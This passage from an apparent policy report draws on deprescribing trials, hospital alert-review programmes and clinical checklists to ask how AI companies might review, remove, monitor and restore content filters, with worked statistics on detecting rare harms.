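The company may have a more modest question, which is whether removing the filter has doubled a harm that already happened once in a million uses. At 100,000 uses a week, it would expect 0.1 harms a week without any change. Counts of rare events vary a lot by chance, so it has to wait until the expected number is large enough for a doubling to stand out:

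| Weeks | Harms expected with no change | Harms expected if the rate doubles | Count that raises the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 or more | 2% | 14% |
| 80 | 8 | 16 | 14 or more | 3% | 73% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 16 or more | 5% | 84% |

So a reasonable test takes 80 to 100 weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and a company working at that pace would replace the model several times before the test ended.

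Releasing the change to everyone would give the same evidence faster, in about a week if the product has 10 million uses a week. But if the rate of harm has doubled, it would also cause ten extra harms in that week, compared with one every ten weeks at the smaller stage. The smaller stage limits the damage because it covers few uses, which is also why it can't reveal rare harm. A harm that happened once in 1,000 uses would still appear there about 100 times in the first week.

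The false-alarm figures also assume that the company checks the count once, at the end. In practice someone will check it every week, and each check is another chance for random variation to look like a problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a false alarm.

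### Signs that come before harm

Since the company can't wait for rare harms, it has to count something more common. It could count near misses, such as fraudulent emails that the model wrote but another safeguard caught. If there are 100 near misses for every harm, the staged release would produce about ten near misses a week, and a doubling would show up in roughly one week instead of 100 weeks. This works only if near misses and harms rise together, which may not happen if a skilled attacker causes serious harm with few near misses.

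The company can also run its own test, for example by sending the unfiltered system 300 harmful requests that the filter used to block. If the system answers none of them, the rule of three puts the true share it would answer below about 1%, provided that the 300 are a fair sample of the harmful requests people send. The test doesn't measure how many people will send such requests.

Reviewing newly allowed requests fills part of that gap. The company keeps the old filter running without letting it block anything, and reviewers read a random sample of the requests it marks. Suppose the change lets through 2,000 more of the 100,000 requests received each week. If reviewers read 300 of the 2,000 and judge 6 harmful, about 40 harmful requests are getting through each week. If they find none, there could still be as many as 20. Sampling 300 from all 100,000 requests would be much less efficient,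 because only about 6 of them would be newly allowed.

Experts can look for weaknesses that ordinary users rarely find. They often use only 10 to 50 test cases and choose each one after seeing the earlier results, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistics. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues solve this by treating the test as a series of bets against the system. Suppose the company requires safe answers to at least 90% of every kind of request, and an expert suspects that one kind gets safe answers only 70% of the time. The expert starts with a score of 1. Each unsafe answer multiplies the score by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. The expert can report a weakness if the score reaches 20, because a system that meets the requirement has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score. If the first three answers are unsafe, the score is already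 27.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system is sound only if the expert's method would eventually find any weakness that exists, and only as the number of tests grows very large. They also count a weakness only if it affects at least a chosen share of requests, so a danger that arises once in a million uses could easily go uncounted.

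### Rules for restoring a safeguard

People who have just removed a filter will be inclined to explain away the first bad signs, so they should write the rules for restoring it beforehand. The pharmacy that narrowed its chatbot's painkiller filter could use these:

| What happens in the trial shops | What the pharmacy does |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a dangerous quantity to someone who seems at risk of self-harm | Switches the old filter on within the hour, then investigates |
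| Reviewers find 3 or more poor answers in 300, such as ones that omit where to get help | Switches the old filter on the same day |
| They find 1 or 2 | Adds no more shops until reviewers have read another 300 |
| Reports double but the share of poor answers in the sample stays the same | Keeps the change and finds out why people are reporting more |
| The records stop arriving for a day | Switches the old filter on until they return |

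The pharmacy can calculate in advance how well a threshold will work. If 0.2% of newly allowed answers are poor, a sample of 300 will contain three or more poor answers about 2% of the time, so false alarms will be rare. If 2% are poor, the chance rises to about 94%. The right threshold also depends on how serious the harm could be. Several days of heartburn are tolerable, but a doctor wouldn't wait that long if a patient developed chest pain after stopping a beta blocker.

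The inventory lists a job as the owner, but for the length of the trial the pharmacy should name a particular person and a deputy to apply the rules, and let either of them restore the filter without asking permission. They should also practise restoring it and time themselves. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o, which would be far too slow for the first row of the table.

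The filter need not be restored in full. The woman of 52 returned to 50 mg of sertraline, half her original dose, and the pharmacy could likewise return to the last version of the filter that caused no trouble. It should record why it did so. *Restarting Medications After Deprescribing in Adults Discharged From Hospital to Skilled Nursing* (Reese, Simmons and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without such a record. The study followed 598 Americans who went from hospital to a nursing facility and then home. Within 90 days of leaving the facility, about 70% had restarted at least one medicine or gone back to at least the old dose. These medicines made up 15.9% of all those that had been stopped or reduced.

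Restarts were most frequent in the first week at home, and patients with more prescribers had more restarts. Some patients probably needed their drug again, while others may have restarted because a doctor never learned that a colleague had stopped it. Reese and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart because nobody had recorded the reasons for the restarts.

A restored filter also needs a date for the next attempt to remove it. When a patient can't manage a dose reduction, NICE advises doctors to record why the drug is continuing and plan to try again later. Without a date, one bad week after removal could keep a filter in place for years, much as withdrawal symptoms mistaken for a relapse can keep a patient on an antidepressant.

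### Harm that restoring cannot undo

Restarting a drug doesn't mend a spine that fractured after the last denosumab injection wore off, or bring back someone who has died of an overdose. Restoring a filter likewise can't reverse a suicide, and it can't recall stolen medical records or a sexual image made without consent once other people have copies. If a chatbot has explained how to make a virus more contagious, the person who asked can keep the answer and pass it on.

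Some other harms are partly reversible. A bank may recover money lost to a fraud, and a company that has kept its records can contact people who received bad medical advice. The company has to do this in addition to switching the filter back on, which protects only people who ask later.

When a harm would be irreversible, the rule for restoring a filter has to take effect before the first incident, for example after one dangerous answer to a test request. Most of the testing has to happen while the old filter is still in place. If the company can't think of a warning sign that would reliably come before the harm, it should keep the filter until it has a replacement that is at least as strong.

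## What trials of medication review and of alert removal found

Trials show fairly clearly that medication reviews reduce the use of unsuitable medicines. The evidence that patients then live longer, fall less often or stay out of hospital is much weaker. Hospitals have found a similar pattern when removing pop-up warnings from their software, the closest tested precedent for a review of AI safeguards.

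### Shorter lists and similar health

The broadest evidence comes from *The effect of deprescribing interventions on mortality and health outcomes* (Quek, Page and colleagues, 2024), which combined 259 studies in which older people reduced or stopped at least one medicine. In the randomised trials of people on many medicines, the odds ratio for death was 0.96, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.09. If 20 of every 100 patients would have died without deprescribing, that range corresponds to about 17 to 21 deaths with it. Falls, fractures, side effects and unplanned admissions did not clearly change either.

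The effect on prescriptions was much clearer. *Deprescribing interventions in older adults*, an overview of 48 earlier reviews, lists 33 pooled results on medicines, such as how many people took or how suitable they were, and 25 favoured deprescribing. But Pstrągowski and colleagues point out that in the 259-study analysis, neither the share of patients with at least one unsuitable drug nor the Drug Burden Index reliably fell.

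Falls may be an exception. Christopher, KC and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Deprescribing Among Older Adults in Primary Care Settings*, combined two trials and found that the odds of a fall were about a third lower with deprescribing. But two trials are limited evidence, and Pstrągowski and colleagues report that withdrawing drugs known to increase the risk of falling did not reduce falls.

A result of "no difference" can still be good news, because a patient who takes three fewer tablets a day and is no worse for it has gained something, and so has whoever pays for the tablets. But this is true only if the trials can rule out serious harm. They do this reasonably well for deaths and badly for withdrawal effects. Only three of the 259 studies contributed to the estimate for withdrawal harms, which was an odds ratio of 2.29 with a range from 0.60 to 8.77. Deprescribing could therefore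 have reduced the odds of these harms by 40% or made them nearly nine times as high.

In 23 of the 37 randomised trials of deprescribing for people on many medicines, the researchers did not describe the withdrawal schedule. Readers can't tell whether those patients tapered over months or stopped overnight, so a doctor might not know how to copy a successful trial. Quek and colleagues concluded that deprescribing is feasible and safe. The data on deaths support calling it safe, but most researchers didn't report withdrawal effects, so the claim is too strong for those.

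### Did tailored reviews save lives?

Quek and colleagues also found that deprescribing seemed to work better when it was specific to the patient. The odds ratio for death was 0.79 (range 0.63 to 0.99) for patient-specific interventions and 1.04 (0.81 to 1.33) for general measures, such as educating doctors or giving them untailored software advice. The ratio was also lower for people aged 65 to 79, at 0.71 (0.51 to 0.99). In the University of Western Australia's *Study shows fewer medications may benefit older people* (2024), Quek suggests that the damage from years of unsuitable medicines may become irreversible, so a review at 85 may be too late.

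Individual attention plausibly helps, but these results are weaker evidence for that than they look. Both ranges end at 0.99, just short of no effect, and researchers who divide their data in several ways will sometimes get such a result by chance. The comparison between tailored and general measures is even weaker because, based on the published ranges, a gap as large as the one between 0.79 and 1.04 would occur about one time in nine even if the two approaches worked equally well.

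### OPERAM

*Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of about as thorough a medication review as a hospital is likely to offer. The trial enrolled 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 or over in four European countries, who had at least three long-term conditions and took a median of nine drugs. The researchers randomly assigned hospital doctors, along with their patients, to structured reviews or usual care. In the review group, a doctor and a pharmacist went through each patient's medicines using software based on the STOPP/START criteria, adjusted the advice after talking to the patient, and sent a report to the GP. This took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

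Staff spent roughly 1,500 hours on the reviews and found at least one prescribing problem in about 86% of the patients they reviewed. Of those patients, 62% had at least one recommendation carried out within two months, usually to stop an unsuitable drug. But over the following year, 21.9% of the review group had a hospital admission caused largely by their medicines, compared with 22.4% of the usual-care group. That difference is about five patients and could easily be chance.

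One possible explanation is that too few patients had anything changed. Only about half of the review group (491 patients) had a recommendation carried out. If the changes cut those patients' risk by 30%, the rate for the whole group would have fallen from 22.4% to about 19%, a fall that the trial's margin of error allows for. But when Blum and colleagues left out patients who had no recommendation carried out, the result was still inconclusive (a hazard ratio of 0.91, with a range from 0.69 to 1.19).

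The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blum and colleagues designed it to detect a 30% reduction in admissions, but they observed a reduction of about 5%. A trial would need around 44,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and more if it assigned patients in groups, as OPERAM did. Hardly any medication review trials are that large, though a 5% reduction would be worth having across a national health service.

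Smaller trials have followed the same pattern. *Pharmacist-Led Deprescribing Interventions in Older Adults* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese trial with 442 hospital patients. After a year, 26.7% of the patients whose medicines had been reviewed were on an unsuitable drug, compared with 37.4% of the others. But 57.2% of the reviewed patients and 59.5% of the others had had an adverse event, a difference too small to mean much.

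### A Dutch trial in which the lists barely shrank

Even the number of medicines can be hard to reduce. In *Deprescribing in older patients with hyperpolypharmacy*, Baas, Heringa and colleagues (2026) gave Dutch pharmacists a day's training in deprescribing and compared their patients with those of pharmacists who gave usual care. The 318 patients were at least 75, took ten or more long-term medicines and received them in packs sorted by dose.

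After six months, the patients of the trained pharmacists had reduced or stopped an average of 2.5 medicines, compared with 1.7 in the other group. The total number of medicines fell by 0.3 in the first group and rose by 0.1 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Health problems and quality of life did not clearly differ between the groups either.

These figures are consistent because Baas and colleagues counted a lower dose, or a switch to a weaker or simpler drug, as a success, and neither shortens the list of medicines. Patients can also start new medicines while they are stopping old ones. The usual-care figure of 1.7 shows that a good deal of stopping and reducing happens without any special programme. In a trial that followed only the trained pharmacists' patients, all 2.5 would have appeared to result from the training.

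Nine patients in the trained pharmacists' group died, compared with three in the other group. Baas and colleagues think the deprescribing is unlikely to be the cause, because most of the nine had not yet stopped or reduced any medicine, and some had not had their review. This reason is convincing, and they could give it only because someone had recorded when each change happened.

### A booklet that got people off sedatives

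The most impressive result in this field came from a booklet, which was much cheaper than a review like OPERAM's. In the EMPOWER trial, reported in *Reduction of Inappropriate Benzodiazepine Prescriptions Among Older Adults Through Direct Patient Education* (2014), Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues posted the eight-page booklet to people aged 65 or over in the Montreal area who had taken benzodiazepines for ten years on average. It contained a quiz about the risks, stories from people who had stopped, other ways to deal with insomnia and anxiety, and a 21-week tapering plan drawn as whole, half and quarter pills, with a request to talk to a doctor or pharmacist before starting.

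Six months later, 27% of the people who received the booklet had stopped taking benzodiazepines, and another 11% had cut their dose. Among those who hadn't yet received it, 5% had stopped. The booklet worked about as well for people on ten or more drugs as for others. *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2026) repeated the experiment with a website for American veterans and again found a large effect.

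The people in the Montreal trial were volunteers, and most of the 2,716 who might have been eligible were not interested. The bigger worry is that someone who stopped taking benzodiazepines could be counted as a success without being any safer. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count a switch to another benzodiazepine as stopping, but Pstrągowski and colleagues report that some people moved to other sedatives that were just as hazardous.

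The main outcome was also whether people stopped taking the drug, not whether they fell less often or thought more clearly. Benzodiazepines are known to increase the risk of falls, but when a New York State policy reduced their use by roughly 60%, hip fractures did not decline by a corresponding amount, according to Pstrągowski and colleagues. Perhaps people took other sedatives instead, or the drugs had caused fewer of the fractures than doctors thought.

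### How Vanderbilt reviewed its alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians about problems such as drug interactions, allergies and overdue vaccinations. Like AI safeguards, these alerts accumulate, and most are false alarms or repeat what clinicians already know. In early 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had 419 alerts that fired 488,425 times a week, and clinicians accepted 1.5% of these warnings.

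McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe how the hospital recruited 24 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff to review alerts in a programme called Clickbusters. Each reviewer chose one or more alerts and followed ten steps:

1. Check what the alert looks like, what triggers it and what it asks people to do.
2. Look up how often it fires and how often people accept it.
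3. Search the project records for past changes, the reasons for them and the people involved.
4. See the alert as its users do, by reading cases in which they overrode it and writing to those who get it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence behind it.
6. Decide whether it should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
7. Discuss the proposal with the clinical and technical staff concerned.
8. Make one or a few changes in a test copy of the system, and keep the old version.
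9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Measure the results and share them.

This is close to the five-step protocol for deprescribing, with more attention to the people who have to put up with the alert. A company could use it almost unchanged for AI safeguards. The fourth step would be the hardest, because a clinician who overrides an alert can type a reason, whereas a person whose request a filter has blocked often just leaves.

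To decide where to start, the hospital sorted the alerts into 141 groups and gave each a burden score. The score gives extra weight to overrides of interruptive alerts, the kind that clinicians have to respond to before they can carry on:

Burden score = total firings + 10 × overrides of interruptive alerts

The alerts about influenza vaccination fired 39,740 times, and clinicians overrode 6,681 of the interruptive ones. Their burden score was 39,740 + (10 × 6,681) = 106,550, which was the 11th highest and in the top band. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, scored 4,398.

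The score measures how annoying an alert is but not what it prevents, so an alert that saves a life every year could score the same as one that has never helped anybody. Like a count of a patient's drugs, the score can help reviewers choose what to review, but it doesn't help them decide what to remove.

### What the reviewers changed

In two rounds of about three months each, the reviewers examined 84 of the 419 alerts. They switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%. McCoy and colleagues tried to exclude changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by the pandemic, by looking at how much firings of the unmodified alerts changed over the same period.

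Switching off a single unnecessary alert about chronic care, which had fired 40,813 times a week, produced more than half of the reduction. Without that change, the reduction would have been about 6%. The second round covered nearly twice as many alerts as the first but achieved less than half the reduction.

The hospital also turned the review into a game. Reviewers earned 4 points for analysing an alert and up to 11 more for designing, building and evaluating a change. The hospital multiplied these points by the sum of the alert's scores for burden and complexity. The influenza alerts had the top score of 10 on both, so analysing them was worth 80 points, and completing every step was worth 300. The prizes included gift cards, a golden mouse trophy and an award for the most clicks removed. Reviewers still left 38% of the alerts unchanged, so the prizes don't seem to have overwhelmed their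 judgement. But it would be risky for a company to give its staff points for loosening filters on dangerous subjects.

McCoy and colleagues' published results give only the number of alerts reviewed, changed and fired. In their tenth step, reviewers are supposed to monitor related measures of clinical quality, but the results include none. They therefore don't show whether any patient missed a treatment because an alert had been removed, or whether anyone benefited because clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

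### Alerts that nobody could agree to switch off

An earlier study in Rotterdam makes the Vanderbilt result look less straightforward. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues picked the 24 drug interaction alerts that clinicians in a hospital overrode most, which made up 72% of all overridden interaction alerts in a month. They asked 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists which of the 24 the hospital could safely turn off for everyone.

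Most of the 24 clinicians wanted to turn some alerts off, but no more than 13 thought the hospital could safely do without the same alert. They disagreed because they knew different things and their departments monitored patients differently. For example, a heart specialist may find a potassium warning pointless because her ward measures potassium every morning, while a surgeon depends on the same warning.

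Unanimity is a very demanding standard, and the study collected opinions without testing them by switching alerts off. Van der Sijs and colleagues also doubted that it was safe to remove alerts for some of the reasons the clinicians gave. But the study shows the danger of asking only the people an alert annoys most. It also suggests that hiding an alert from departments that don't need it is better than removing it for everyone. For an AI company, the equivalent would be lifting a restriction on a subject only for verified users.

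Frequent overrides are also weak evidence that an alert is useless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug interaction alerts from the American clinicians who overrode them most. Researchers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. These clinicians were not typical, but under Vanderbilt's formula, each inappropriate override of an interruptive alert would have added ten points to the case for reviewing that alert.

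Sometimes an alert covers an important subject but has the wrong trigger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them asked nurses to arrange an assessment for patients with suicidal thoughts, and the nurses overrode it 98% of the time. An expert panel found that the alert responded to old diagnoses, such as depression, on a patient's general list instead of the reason the patient was in hospital. Correcting the trigger would have stopped the interruptions without deleting the alert.

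### Why so few alerts are retired

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people, who described a Boston hospital that was reluctant to add alerts but rarely changed or retired existing ones. Committee members said that their colleagues worried more about a missed warning than about a hundred needless ones. A change could take months to pass from committee to committee. A member of the technical team called an alert that clinicians accept 20% of the time "a really good" one, and admitted that the team had neglected to check alerts after launch.

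Only a few of these people were responsible for the alerts, so other hospitals may do better. But a safety team at an AI company would have the same incentives. It would probably hear much more about a disaster caused by removing a filter than about a filter it kept that wasted a million people's time.

### Did anyone come to harm?

It is hard to find later studies that counted harmed patients after a hospital switched off alerts. Research on software that warns or advises clinicians about medication seldom uses harm as its main measure. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of studies in primary and long-term care, lists only five whose main outcome was harm to patients, such as injuries or unplanned admissions. Those five tested the use of such software, not the removal of warnings.

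McCoy and colleagues note that adding alerts has not consistently improved patients' health, which is some indirect evidence that removing a typical alert would do little harm. But this finding is an average over many alerts, and an alert that catches a fatal drug interaction twice a year would hardly affect it. The safest conclusion is that hospitals can stop many alerts from firing without anyone noticing harm, but nobody seems to have looked for harm very carefully.

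### What this predicts for AI safeguards

If AI companies start reviewing their safeguards, they will probably soon report large falls in blocked requests. Anthropic's 85% fall in biology fallbacks is already one example. At both Vanderbilt and the Mayo Clinic, a few alerts caused much of the trouble, and a few of a company's filters may well do the same. A second round of review would then reduce blocked requests by less and take more work.

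Some of these reductions will be smaller than they seem. A company could remove a filter and find that the model now refuses the same requests itself, much as some people in Montreal swapped one sedative for another. It could also add three safeguards in the months it takes to retire two, as the Dutch patients started new medicines. It should therefore measure how often all the safeguards together block harmless requests, and compare that rate with the rate for a group of users whose safeguards it has not changed.

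Better outcomes will be much harder to show, mainly because researchers can find records of hospital admissions but usually not of frauds committed with a chatbot's help. A company with hundreds of millions of users could quickly run a trial with 44,000 people to find out whether programmers finish their work sooner or whether students come back the next day. Companies are therefore likely to have good evidence that a change made their products more convenient, and much poorer evidence that it was safe.

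A review of safeguards has one clear advantage over a medication review, which is that a single fix can help many people. The OPERAM teams had to start afresh with each patient, and what they learned about one was of little use for the next. At Vanderbilt, the organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme and some reviewers spent as few as two hours, and every clinician who used the system benefited. When a company fixes a bad filter, the fix likewise applies to everyone, as does the mistaken removal of a good one.

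Another difference between alerts and most AI filters affects the prediction. Clinicians can ignore an alert, so removing one that everybody ignores changes very little, whereas removing a filter always changes what people can get, because it blocks requests whether or not users agree. The hospital evidence applies more directly to safeguards that depend on people paying attention, such as prompts asking a programmer to approve each step an agent takes, or warnings sent to a security team by a monitor. If people approve 98% of those prompts without reading them, cutting the number could make the system safer as well as quicker. Vanderbilt hoped for the same effect from removing alerts, but we can't tell from its published results whether it happened.

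## Where a checklist cannot replace judgement

Vanderbilt's ten steps covered what to look up, whom to ask and how to test a change. The sixth step was to decide whether the alert should exist, and reviewers had to use their own judgement for that. Specialists in the care of older people have tried to go further by writing the decisions into explicit criteria, such as Beers and STOPP/START. Doctors have used such lists for 35 years, long enough to see what rules do well and where they fail.

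### The published lists

Mark Beers, an American doctor, developed the first list in 1991 to reduce unsuitable prescribing in nursing homes. The Beers Criteria now cover most people aged 65 or over. They name drugs to avoid altogether, drugs to avoid with a particular illness or another drug, and drugs that need a lower dose when the kidneys are weak. According to Firebaugh's *Medications-Beers Criteria* (2026), the American Geriatrics Society has aimed to update them every three years since 2012, but the latest full edition dates from 2023. PharMerica's *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* (2026) described an update as due in 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. In July 2025 the society released a companion list of safer alternatives, announced in *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025). Doctors need such a list because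 a patient who stops taking an unsuitable sleeping tablet still needs help sleeping.

The main European list is STOPP/START. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3, which has 190 rules. The 133 STOPP rules flag drugs that a patient may be better off without, and the 57 START rules flag useful drugs that the patient has not been prescribed. Eleven specialists from eight countries rated each proposed rule online, without meeting, so that a senior colleague could not sway the rest. A rule was included only if at least three-quarters of them agreed with it.

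STOPPFrail is a shorter list of 25 rules for frail people approaching the end of life. A doctor can use it only after judging that the patient's death within a year would not be a surprise, and none of the rules can replace that judgement.

Two pharmacists who apply one of these rules to the same record should get the same answer. The rules are also quick to use, and a computer can apply many of them to a whole population. Pstrągowski and colleagues mention researchers who applied both Beers and STOPP/START to the health records of older people in a Canadian province. Rules about interactions, duplicate drugs and length of treatment require only pharmacy dispensing records. Others require a diagnosis, a blood test or a prognosis, which those records don't contain.

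The choice of checklist matters too, because a prescription could pass one and fail another. *Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing Identified Using STOPP/START Version 3 in Geriatric Patients* cites an analysis of 58 such tools that found limited overlap between them.

STOPP/START is meant to help doctors cut back lists of medicines that have grown too long, but its own list of rules has also grown, from 87 in 2008 to 114 in 2015 and 190 in 2023. In the 2023 revision, the panel removed only three of the 114 old rules as obsolete or redundant. O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the growth mostly to new evidence, but they accept that the list is now hard to use without software.

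### What happened to the software's recommendations

The OPERAM trial used software to apply the previous version of STOPP/START, and its reviews did not clearly reduce drug-related hospital admissions. O'Mahony and colleagues report that more than half of the software's recommendations were not clinically relevant to the patient.

*Hospital physicians' and older patients' agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations* (Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2022) covers one Dutch hospital in the trial. A doctor and a pharmacist discarded the software's irrelevant recommendations, then discussed the remaining 371 with 139 patients and their hospital doctors. Both patient and doctor agreed to about 61% of these. If the same held across the trial, fewer than about 30 of every 100 recommendations from the software would have ended in an agreed change.

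The reasons for refusal are more informative than the rate. Patients and doctors accepted 27 of 49 recommendations to stop a benzodiazepine or similar sleeping tablet. Nearly all the refusals came from patients, who commonly said that they had taken the drug for years without falls or sleepiness, or that they were dependent on it. The rule was correct about the drug's risks in each case, but it could not determine how much those risks should matter to the patient. Other recommendations no longer applied once the conversation revealed a fact missing from the medical record, as happened with roughly a fifth of the refused recommendations to stop a stomach protector.

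One STOPP rule, which flags any drug without an evidence-based indication, produced more than half of the stopping recommendations at this hospital. It should flag the 84-year-old woman's stomach protector if her record shows that she stopped the painkiller. It could easily miss her nitrate, because the hospital may have recorded "angina" after her one episode of chest pain, and software that checks only for a recorded diagnosis would count that as a valid indication.

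A rule that suits most patients can also be wrong for a particular one. Antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin stop blood cells from clumping, and anticoagulants slow clotting in another way. Taken together they can cause serious bleeding, so interaction software flags the combination as dangerous. Pstrągowski and colleagues note that it is nonetheless appropriate for selected patients who have both narrowed heart arteries and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Someone with atrial fibrillation who has just had a stent put into a heart artery may need both drugs for some months, after which the bleeding risk usually outweighs the benefit. The combination can therefore stop being appropriate within a year, and a doctor who has learned to click past the warning may miss the change.

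Such warnings are common. In a study that Pstrągowski and colleagues describe, 77.5% of 404 older hospital patients with heart disease had at least one potentially severe interaction. *Intervention protocol*, the paper that set out OPERAM's method, warned that less relevant recommendations cause alert fatigue and that STOPP/START also misses some of an individual patient's problems.

### Language models as medication reviewers

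Computers do well at the mechanical part of medication review. Pstrągowski and colleagues describe a classifier, trained on prescriptions for Chinese outpatients, that flagged drugs on the Beers list with 97.8% accuracy. They also describe a test of GPT-4o on the records of older emergency patients who took many medicines. GPT-4o first had to pick out the deprescribing rules relevant to each patient's drugs. It did this better than trained junior reviewers, scoring 0.86 on F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms (1 is perfect).

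The system's second task was to decide whether each flagged rule applied to the patient, and its score fell to 0.58. If it had wrongly applied rules as often as it missed them, that score would mean that 42 of every 100 rules it said applied did not, and that it missed 42 of every 100 that did. It struggled with complicated exceptions and gaps in the records, and it recommended stopping medicines too often. In one case it suggested stopping the anticoagulant of a patient who had recently had a blood clot. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so a pharmacist could not have saved time by checking only its low-confidence answers.

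This was a single study of a model released in 2024, and current models are far more capable. They would probably handle the complicated exceptions much better, but they still could not read a diagnosis that was missing from the records. A fair test of a current model would let it question the patient and the GP, as the Dutch doctor and pharmacist did.

An AI company could divide the work in a similar way. A language model could go through 400 safeguards in an afternoon and list those with no owner or no recent test. Its suggestions about which to remove would deserve more checking, especially when a former employee remembers the reason for a safeguard but nobody wrote it down.

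### The Liverpool Care Pathway

A hospital and a hospice in Liverpool developed the Liverpool Care Pathway in the late 1990s to bring hospice standards of care to people dying on ordinary wards. It was partly a deprescribing checklist. Once staff judged that a patient was in the last days or hours of life, it prompted them to stop medicines and tests that no longer helped, prescribe for pain and distress, consider whether the patient needed fluids, and talk to the family. Hospitals across Britain adopted it.

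After complaints from relatives, the British government commissioned an independent review, chaired by Julia Neuberger. Its report, *More Care, Less Pathway* (2013), concluded that people died peacefully and with dignity where staff used the pathway well, but that staff in other places had treated it as a tick-box exercise. Some relatives said that nobody had told them a patient was on the pathway, or that staff had refused a thirsty patient a drink. Some hospitals had also received payments for meeting targets linked to the pathway, which rewarded them for completed forms. The review recommended replacing the pathway with a care plan for each patient, and hospitals in England phased it out by July 2014.

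Everything on the form depended on the judgement that the patient was dying, which doctors often can't make reliably, even days before a death. If they were wrong, a nurse could complete every later box correctly and still harm the patient. The form was also poor evidence of what had happened on the ward, because a tick beside "discussed with family" looked the same whether the conversation took an hour or two minutes in a corridor.

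The review relied heavily on relatives and staff who came forward, so it can't show how often the pathway went wrong. Withdrawing the form also didn't improve anyone's judgement. A ward with too few experienced staff to use the pathway properly would probably struggle to write good individual plans too.

### What checklists do better than people

Omissions are easy to overlook because patients don't complain about missing a drug they have never heard of. Someone with atrial fibrillation who should be on an anticoagulant may feel well until they have a stroke, and a doctor using a START rule can identify that person in time. *Deprescribing*, a 2026 review, credits STOPP/START with finding both unsuitable prescriptions and omissions that doctors might otherwise have missed. A review of AI safeguards needs the same kind of rule, because an inventory of existing safeguards can't show a risk that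 has none. The reviewer also has to go through a list of risks and check which safeguard covers each.

An existing rule is harder to dismiss than a concern someone raises while a decision is being made. If OpenAI had required a test for every risk it had already discussed, the missing flattery test would have delayed the GPT-4o update, however good the other results looked.

Expert judgement also varies. The Rotterdam clinicians, for example, could not agree on a single alert to switch off. With a rule, the decision depends less on who is in the meeting. A rule also leaves a record, so a later reviewer can see what the previous one checked and whether the rule was at fault.

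The best results have come from using rules and judgement together. In SENATOR, a large European trial in which software produced the advice, doctors followed only about 15% of it. O'Mahony and colleagues contrast this with an earlier trial at a single hospital, where a research doctor applied STOPP/START without software and explained each suggestion to colleagues in person. Those colleagues followed 81% of the suggestions to stop a drug and 87% of those to start one, and patients had significantly fewer drug reactions in hospital. One hospital is limited evidence, and the researcher may simply have been persuasive. But the two trials used similar rules, and a large difference was that in the earlier one a doctor thought about each patient before passing the suggestion on.

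### Which questions about a safeguard a rule can settle

Anyone can look up the answers to some questions about an AI safeguard, but others require a judgement about what people outside the company will do.

| Subject | What a rule can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether the inventory names a job and someone currently holds it | Whether that person understands the safeguard |
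| Test result | Whether someone tested the current model with and without the safeguard | Whether the test requests resemble real misuse |
| Way back | Whether staff have restored the old version within the time allowed | Whether restoring it would undo the harm |
| Threat | When the last known attempt occurred | Whether the people behind it have given up or are waiting |
| Attackers | Whether outside experts tried to exploit the gap | Whether someone more patient or skilled would succeed |
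| Log | Whether a planted test request appears in it | Why nobody else has triggered the safeguard |

Suppose the pharmacy's painkiller filter has blocked nothing for three months. A simple rule that removes any filter with no blocks in 90 days would delete it. But the filter may have stopped working after a software update, which staff can check in a minute by sending it a request it should block. They can also check whether another safeguard now catches the same requests first.

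If the filter works and nothing else is catching the requests, a lack of blocked requests is harder to interpret. Customers may have stopped asking, or they may have found wording that the filter doesn't recognise, in which case it is failing to catch them. Someone has to try different wordings, read a sample of the conversations that got through and judge which explanation is right, and two sensible people could disagree about the same sample.

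The date of the last attempt is just as ambiguous. People may have stopped trying a trick because it fails on every current model, or because the filter deters them.

The checkable questions are therefore better for stopping a removal than for approving one. If a safeguard lacks an owner, a test result or a way to restore it, the company should wait to remove it until all three are in place. The reviewer can then begin to consider whether the safeguard is still needed. A company that treated a completed checklist as permission to remove a safeguard would repeat the mistake some hospitals made with the Liverpool Care Pathway.

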